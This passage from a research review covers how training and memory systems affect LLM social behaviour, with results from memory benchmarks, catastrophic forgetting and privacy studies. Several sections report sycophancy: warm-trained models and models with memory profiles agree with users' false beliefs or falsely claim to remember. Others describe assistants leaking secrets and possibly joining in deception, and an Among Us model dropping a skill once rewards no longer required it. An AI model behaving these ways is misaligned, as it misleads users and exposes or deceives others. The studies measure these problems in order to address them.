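|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.8 to 7.4 points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The false-belief questions measure sycophancy. For example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. A warm model is more likely to agree.

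The control experiments are convincing evidence that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their shorter replies explained little of the difference in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

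Ibrahim and colleagues, however, trained models to sound warm, not to understand people. They measured warmth by how much more likely a text was to follow "the friend said" than "the stranger said". Their experiment shows that changing a model's tone can affect its factual accuracy, but not that better emotional inference makes a model less accurate.

The same risk applies to conversation training that rewards relationships. The main results for Sotopia-RL, SocialRL and OMAR cover goals and social skills but not whether the models still correct a sad user's mistake. Developers could test this by asking the models the same factual questions before and after training, with and without signs of distress.

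They could also reward accuracy alongside empathy, but how they combine the two scores matters. Suppose a reply scores 1 for empathy and 0 for accuracy. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, so empathy partly makes up for a false answer. Multiplying them gives 0, so the model gets no reward for a comforting but false reply.

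## What carries over from one session to the next

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot in session 1 that she lied to Tom about liking the scarf he gave her. In session 7, she asks for help replying to Tom, who wants to buy her matching gloves. A good reply would thank him without encouraging him to buy them. To write it, the chatbot needs to understand white lies in general and to know that Ruth told this one.

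The model's general understanding of people is in its weights, so it lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. The fact about Ruth reaches session 7 only through a memory store. Better social training and a better memory store can't substitute for each other, because the model needs the store to recall that fact and the training to understand why Ruth would lie to be kind.

### Forty episodes with the same person

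*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* tests whether models use what they have learned about someone over a long acquaintance. It links SOTOPIA role-plays into chains of 40 episodes, in which the same two characters keep meeting with new private goals. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters. In one version, they received full transcripts of all earlier episodes, and in the other, a summary of 200 to 300 words of each, covering what happened, the negotiating tactics and what the character had learned about the other person.

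With full transcripts, all three models became less believable and worse at achieving their goals as the chain of episodes went on. GPT-4o declined most. Models sometimes confused the two characters or pursued a goal from an earlier episode. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored near the maximum throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than with transcripts. Summaries of 300 words worked best, followed by 50 words and then 1,000.

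The scoring probably exaggerates the fall in believability. GPT-4 gives each character an initial score from 0 to 10, then goes through a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or opening the conversation abruptly:

believability = initial score − 5 × number of failed checks, or 0 if the result is negative

One failed check lowers a score of 9 to 4, and a second lowers it to 0. A character who chats for too long after reaching a goal therefore loses as many points as one who forgets who they are.

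The researchers added the checklist because GPT-4 had been overlooking faults, mostly late in the chain, when there was much more text to read. A human reviewer checked 800 of the checklist verdicts and disagreed with 72 of the 400 failures and 57 of the 400 passes. One instruction also contradicts itself, because a score of 1 means a pass but the prompt tells GPT-4 to give a 1 to characters who keep talking long after reaching their goal. GPT-4's scores for goal completion, which did not include this penalty, fell as well, so the decline is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

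Most episodes in the chain don't require any knowledge of earlier ones. The high scores with summaries therefore mainly show that a short history distracts models less than a long one. To test whether models use their memories, the researchers wrote five harder scenarios that depend on past events. In one, a character at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team. The character once helped this friend in the same situation.

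In these scenarios, GPT-4o scored 5.9 out of 10 for achieving its goals without memory and 6.9 with summaries. The other models scored between 6.6 and 6.8 with summaries. People who played opposite a model kept their high scores. In another episode, a person who needed to borrow $3,000 remembered that a friend was a graphic designer with many drawings to finish, and offered to help with them for a share of the earnings. The friend agreed to pay $2,000 instead of the usual $500.

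The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. If one character gets the trivia answer, the other has failed to keep it secret, so two models playing each other can't both get full marks. If the human score covers only the person's side, the comparison favours people. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and its models date from 2024. Newer studies use newer models, but most of those studies test memory for facts or tasks.

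### Four steps where a fact can go missing

Ruth's admission has to survive four steps before it can improve the reply in session 7:

| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing | The summary of session 1 mentions the scarf but not the lie |
| Updating | Ruth tells Tom the truth in session 4, but the old note stays |
| Retrieving | Ruth asks about gloves, so the search misses the note about the scarf |
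| Applying | The note is in the context, but the model still writes that she adores the scarf |

A bad reply doesn't reveal which step failed. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, narrow it down by asking each question under three conditions. In the first, the system works normally. In the second, a perfect search finds the relevant items among whatever the system stored. In the third, the model receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. Then

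writing loss = accuracy with original text − accuracy with perfect search

retrieval loss = accuracy with perfect search − normal accuracy

application loss = 100% − accuracy with original text

Suppose a system answers 50% of questions correctly in normal use, 70% with perfect search and 95% when given the original text. Failures in writing information to memory then account for 25 points of the lost accuracy, failures in retrieving it for 20, and failures in applying it for 5. This system would gain little from a model that reasons better about what it reads.

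Zhu and colleagues ran ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions containing facts such as budgets, diets and project decisions. The table compares three of them, each with an older and a newer model:

| Memory system | Model | Facts missing by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw text | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
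| Search over raw text | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| Running summary | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 15 points | 56% |
| Running summary | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 24 points | 35% |
| Notes the model manages | GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
| Notes the model manages | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3 points | 4% |

Keeping the raw text and searching it preserves every fact, but the search returns the wrong entry more often as similar entries accumulate. A newer model helps only a little, because it can't use a passage the search doesn't return, though it helps far more when it also writes the notes.

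Zhu and colleagues stress that no memory system is best on every measure. But with Claude Haiku 5.5, both the self-managed notes and the SimpleMem system lost no more than 6 percentage points on any measure. So even a small recent model seems able to retain plain facts for 50 sessions with either system.

These questions named the fact they wanted, which makes it easier to find. When a request only depended on the fact, such as one for an email to "my gym", accuracy fell from the earliest sessions. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information. Ruth's request about the gloves is one of these harder requests because it doesn't mention a lie.

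### Keeping the original words or rewriting them

Many memory systems use a language model to turn conversations into short entries. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, a widely used system of this kind, on longer conversations made by joining several sessions together. When they joined more sessions, Mem0 stored fewer entries and less text in total, and it lost more of the evidence needed to answer later questions.

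Their own system, Threader, keeps the original wording of conversations, splits it by topic and searches it. With GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Threader scored 90.6% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations, while the best system that rewrites conversations scored 84.8%. Threader had learned where to split conversations partly from LongMemEval sessions, which may have raised its score. But it also led on a second test, PersonaMem, by 70% to 65%.

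Threader did worse than a rewriting system called MemOS on some questions about preferences. Judging by the percentages, Threader answered 19 of 30 such questions correctly in LongMemEval with the smaller GPT-5-nano, while MemOS answered all 30. With GPT-5-mini, the difference shrank to one question. With raw text, the answering model has to work out what scattered remarks reveal about a person, which is difficult for small models. The same problem could affect social information. For example, Ruth may never write that she hides disappointment from colleagues, even if several of her stories show it.

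Keeping only the latest messages doesn't work over many sessions. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared five memory methods using a model with 7 billion weights. On a set of long conversations, searching by meaning found 57% of the relevant passages, while none of the other four methods, which included keeping recent messages and writing summaries, found more than 0.5%. Even with the best method, the model's answers had an average word-overlap F1 of 0.16 across three datasets, though this understates how many were right because the measure also penalises correct answers for extra words.

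### When the facts change

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested whether systems stop using information that is no longer true. They simulated ten users talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version averages 1,991 sessions per user. Users change their preferences, revise plans and withdraw earlier information. Each answer gets a score of

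share of current facts included − w × share of outdated facts used, or 0 if the result is negative

The weight w is the number of outdated facts to avoid divided by the total number of facts on the checklist. If a reply should include three current facts and avoid one outdated one, w is 1/4, and a reply that includes all four scores 0.75. This penalty is mild for an error that could ruin the whole reply. For example, if Ruth has already told Tom the truth, a message that keeps up the pretence is useless even if every other detail is right.

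Scores still fell steeply over time. On questions about stored facts, the best memory system, A-Mem, dropped from 72 out of 100 after a week to 41 after a quarter. GPT-5.2, which read as much of the history as fitted into its context, went from 25 to 23. Combining facts from several sessions was much harder, and no system scored above 11 after a quarter. The memory systems all used the older GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so a newer model might do better with the same memories.

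The errors differed between tasks. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations and found that 16 used a preference the user had since changed. In each of 25 wrong answers to questions that required combining facts, the system had failed to retrieve some of the evidence.

Another mistake is to treat old information as current. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 service tasks, such as making reservations for returning customers. The agents often skipped a necessary check, for example of a customer's current membership status, apparently because they relied on information from an earlier session. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 48% in all three.

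Merin and colleagues count a task as failed if the agent skips a required check, even when the final result is right. This scoring understates the quality of service a customer would receive, but it catches lucky guesses. For Ruth's chatbot, the equivalent check would be to ask whether Tom still thinks she likes the scarf.

### Remembering people as well as facts

Planning a group trip is closer to a social problem, because each person's wishes depend on someone else's. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 270 such trips. In each, one traveller already has a plan, and five to eight others join in later sessions. One might want to have dinner with Rebecca, another traveller, on the second day, while someone else might want a hotel with a higher rating than hers.

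No system completed even 1% of the trips, but this is a strict standard because each traveller's plan has 30 slots. By a more lenient measure, a small GPT-5 model met about 52% of the requirements when it had the full history. Adding one of five memory systems lowered this to 0–36%, and search systems achieved 45–51%. External memory did help with long web searches, where the full history was harder to use. The same model's success rate on these searches rose from 6% with the full history to 28% with a simple keyword search.

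He and colleagues identify failures both to remember information and to use it, but the travellers state their wishes openly. The model doesn't have to work out that someone is only being polite. Most of the other tests have the same limitation:

| Study | What the system must remember | Does it test social information? |
|---|---|---|
| *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* | Another character's tastes, habits and past behaviour | Yes |
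| He and colleagues | Purchases, search results, proofs and travellers' wishes | Only wishes stated openly |
| Uddin and colleagues | A user's preferences, activities and goals | Preferences, but not relationships |
| Cai and colleagues | Facts and preferences from past chats | Preferences |
| Merin and colleagues | Past requests and changing preferences | Mostly service tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Budgets, diets and project decisions | No |
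| Cherif | Passages from past conversations and documents | Mostly facts |

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 188 games of Avalon and kept a record of each player's earlier roles and behaviour. The agents remembered who had deceived them, and players with good reputations joined teams 46% more often. The agents also described the same player as "straightforward" when it played on the good side and "subtle" when it played on the evil side.

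The game assigns roles at random, so someone who was evil last time is no more likely to be evil now. Remembering how that player behaves when evil could still help. The extra team places show that memory affected the agents' decisions, but not that the agents became better at finding the evil players.

Ruth admitted that she lied to spare Tom's feelings, so the note "Ruth lies" would be a poor guide to whether she is telling the chatbot the truth about her rent. A useful note would include whom she deceived, about what, and why.

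*SubtleMemory* (2026) tests a related problem by placing contradictory claims in separate sessions without pointing out the conflict. If Ruth says in one session that she loves the scarf and in another that she hates it, she may have lied, changed her mind or made a joke. A system that overwrites the first statement with the second loses the evidence needed to tell which.

*DyadMem* (2026) treats the history between a user and a particular assistant as a separate kind of memory, because two assistants serving the same person may need to behave differently. For example, Ruth may have asked only one of them never to joke about the scarf. The benchmark covers 3,065 multi-session histories and gives separate scores for capturing, updating and recalling information.

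### When memory makes a model worse

Models can hold on to old impressions for too long. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had models play repeated games in which players can cooperate or betray each other. Some models mostly betrayed the other player when they had no history, cooperated most when they saw up to about five past rounds, and cooperated less as the history grew longer. Trust seems to recover more slowly after a betrayal when models see a long record. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated consistently across several of the games, so not all models have this problem.

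Stored profiles can also encourage sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models using two weeks of real context from each of 38 people. Excessive agreement rose most when models had a profile built from the user's past conversations, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with artificial context that didn't come from the user, so context length alone may cause part of the effect.

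Jain and Park also measured how often models adopted the user's point of view. This increased only when a model could accurately infer that view from the context, so better social understanding can make sycophancy worse.

How software writes memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Extracting memories from the conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase, possibly because extraction drops the surrounding discussion. If Ruth says Tom is oversensitive and the chatbot gives reasons to doubt it, the system may store only her opinion.

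A stored profile could have this effect because the model recognises the user's views, or because any personal description makes it more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets up a test that can tell these explanations apart. Each model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person. If the other person's profile raises agreement just as much, recognising the user's views can't be the cause.

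*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three ways stored information leads to sycophancy: the model agrees with a recorded belief, flatters the user's self-image, or defers to expertise the user once claimed. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds cases where the user makes false claims about the memory itself. Ruth might insist in session 7 that she already told the chatbot about confessing to Tom, although she never mentioned it. A sycophantic model would agree that it remembers, while a careful one would say it has no record of this without denying it, because the memory store could have lost a real conversation.

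### Telling the wrong person

A good memory creates a different risk when an assistant talks to other people for its user. If Tom asks Ruth's assistant what colour gloves she wants, the assistant can use what Ruth has admitted to it to plan a tactful answer, but it mustn't reveal the admission to Tom. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users sort their contacts by level of trust and decide which kinds of information each level may receive. Users can also add exceptions, such as hiding one event from Tom. Before the assistant replies, the software removes whatever the recipient isn't allowed to know or makes it less specific.

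The researchers tested this in ten scripted Chinese social scenarios, each covering about 7 to 18 months. Without EP-Mem, about 74% of replies revealed something the recipient wasn't supposed to know, compared with 18% with it. An automated judge's score for how much useful information the replies contained fell only slightly, from 4.56 to 4.38.

EP-Mem also raised accuracy at judging who may know what from 22% to 68%, but part of that gap came from how the models reported their answers. When the researchers also examined the reasoning, the ordinary model's score rose to 48% while EP-Mem's stayed at 68%, a difference of ten correct answers out of 50.

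The test of replies was easier than real use because the researchers supplied the relevant sessions, which ordinary retrieval couldn't find reliably. In a small check on material from another benchmark, EP-Mem still had a violation rate of 46.5%. Ruth would be unwise to trust such an assistant with a secret that could seriously hurt someone.

EP-Mem can also record that one contact knows the truth and another has heard a cover story. This would help Ruth's assistant avoid exposing her, but it could also involve the assistant in deceiving Tom. When nothing is suitable to share, the system politely avoids the question, which would keep Ruth's secret without telling Tom anything false.

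### Whether a trained skill survives later training

A model's developer can erase its understanding of white lies through further training, though nothing a user types can. Developers often fine-tune an existing model for a new purpose, such as using software tools, and this can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can affect reasoning and safety behaviour as well as performance on particular tasks.

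How much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends partly on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It tested Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and learned the new task at least as well.

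Chen and colleagues trace the advantage to the text the model learns from. Supervised examples usually come from another writer, so they may push the model towards answers it would rarely have given. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which usually requires a smaller change to the model.

*RL's Razor* (2025) measures the size of the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers before and after training. One form of it is

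KL = sum over all answers of p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(old))

Suppose a model originally calls Ruth's thanks a white lie half the time and sincere the other half. If training changes the split to 60–40, the KL divergence from the original is 0.02. If it changes the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37. Across dozens of training runs, a larger divergence predicted more forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new tasks with a much smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning did.

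This measure doesn't explain everything. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to answer science questions and examined the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but disrupted more of those circuits. Developers may therefore have to choose between training a model quickly and preserving its earlier abilities.

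Mixing old material into the new training can make that choice easier. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that replaying some of the text from a model's initial training greatly reduced forgetting, even when each training step made large changes. If the original data is unavailable, a language model can generate similar text to use instead. Developers could try to protect a social skill in the same way, by mixing in varied social questions.

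These experiments on forgetting mostly measured knowledge, arithmetic and similar abilities, so they can't establish how long the effects of social training last. Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us experiment is more relevant, because their model lost its ability to identify impostors once it could earn rewards without using that ability. Reinforcement learning may generally cause less forgetting, but it doesn't protect a skill that the new reward doesn't require.

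Replacing the model can also damage what the system remembers about a user. Zhu and colleagues tested a system whose memory the model regularly condenses, and switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30. By session 50, the system had lost an extra 64% of its stored facts compared with a run that kept the old model. The switch barely affected systems that searched stored text. If a developer upgraded the model in Ruth's chatbot, it could get better at understanding white lies but lose the stored fact that she told one within a few sessions.

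The experiments on training through whole conversations mainly tested models in separate role-plays, while LIFELONG SOTOPIA used models without that training. Testing trained models on LIFELONG SOTOPIA would show whether the training still helps once the characters have known each other for a long time. A model with fixed weights carries nothing from one episode to the next unless it is given the history, so the comparison between trained and untrained models needs to include the history. If the trained model's lead shrank as the history grew, the skill would still be in its weights, but the model would be failing to use it.
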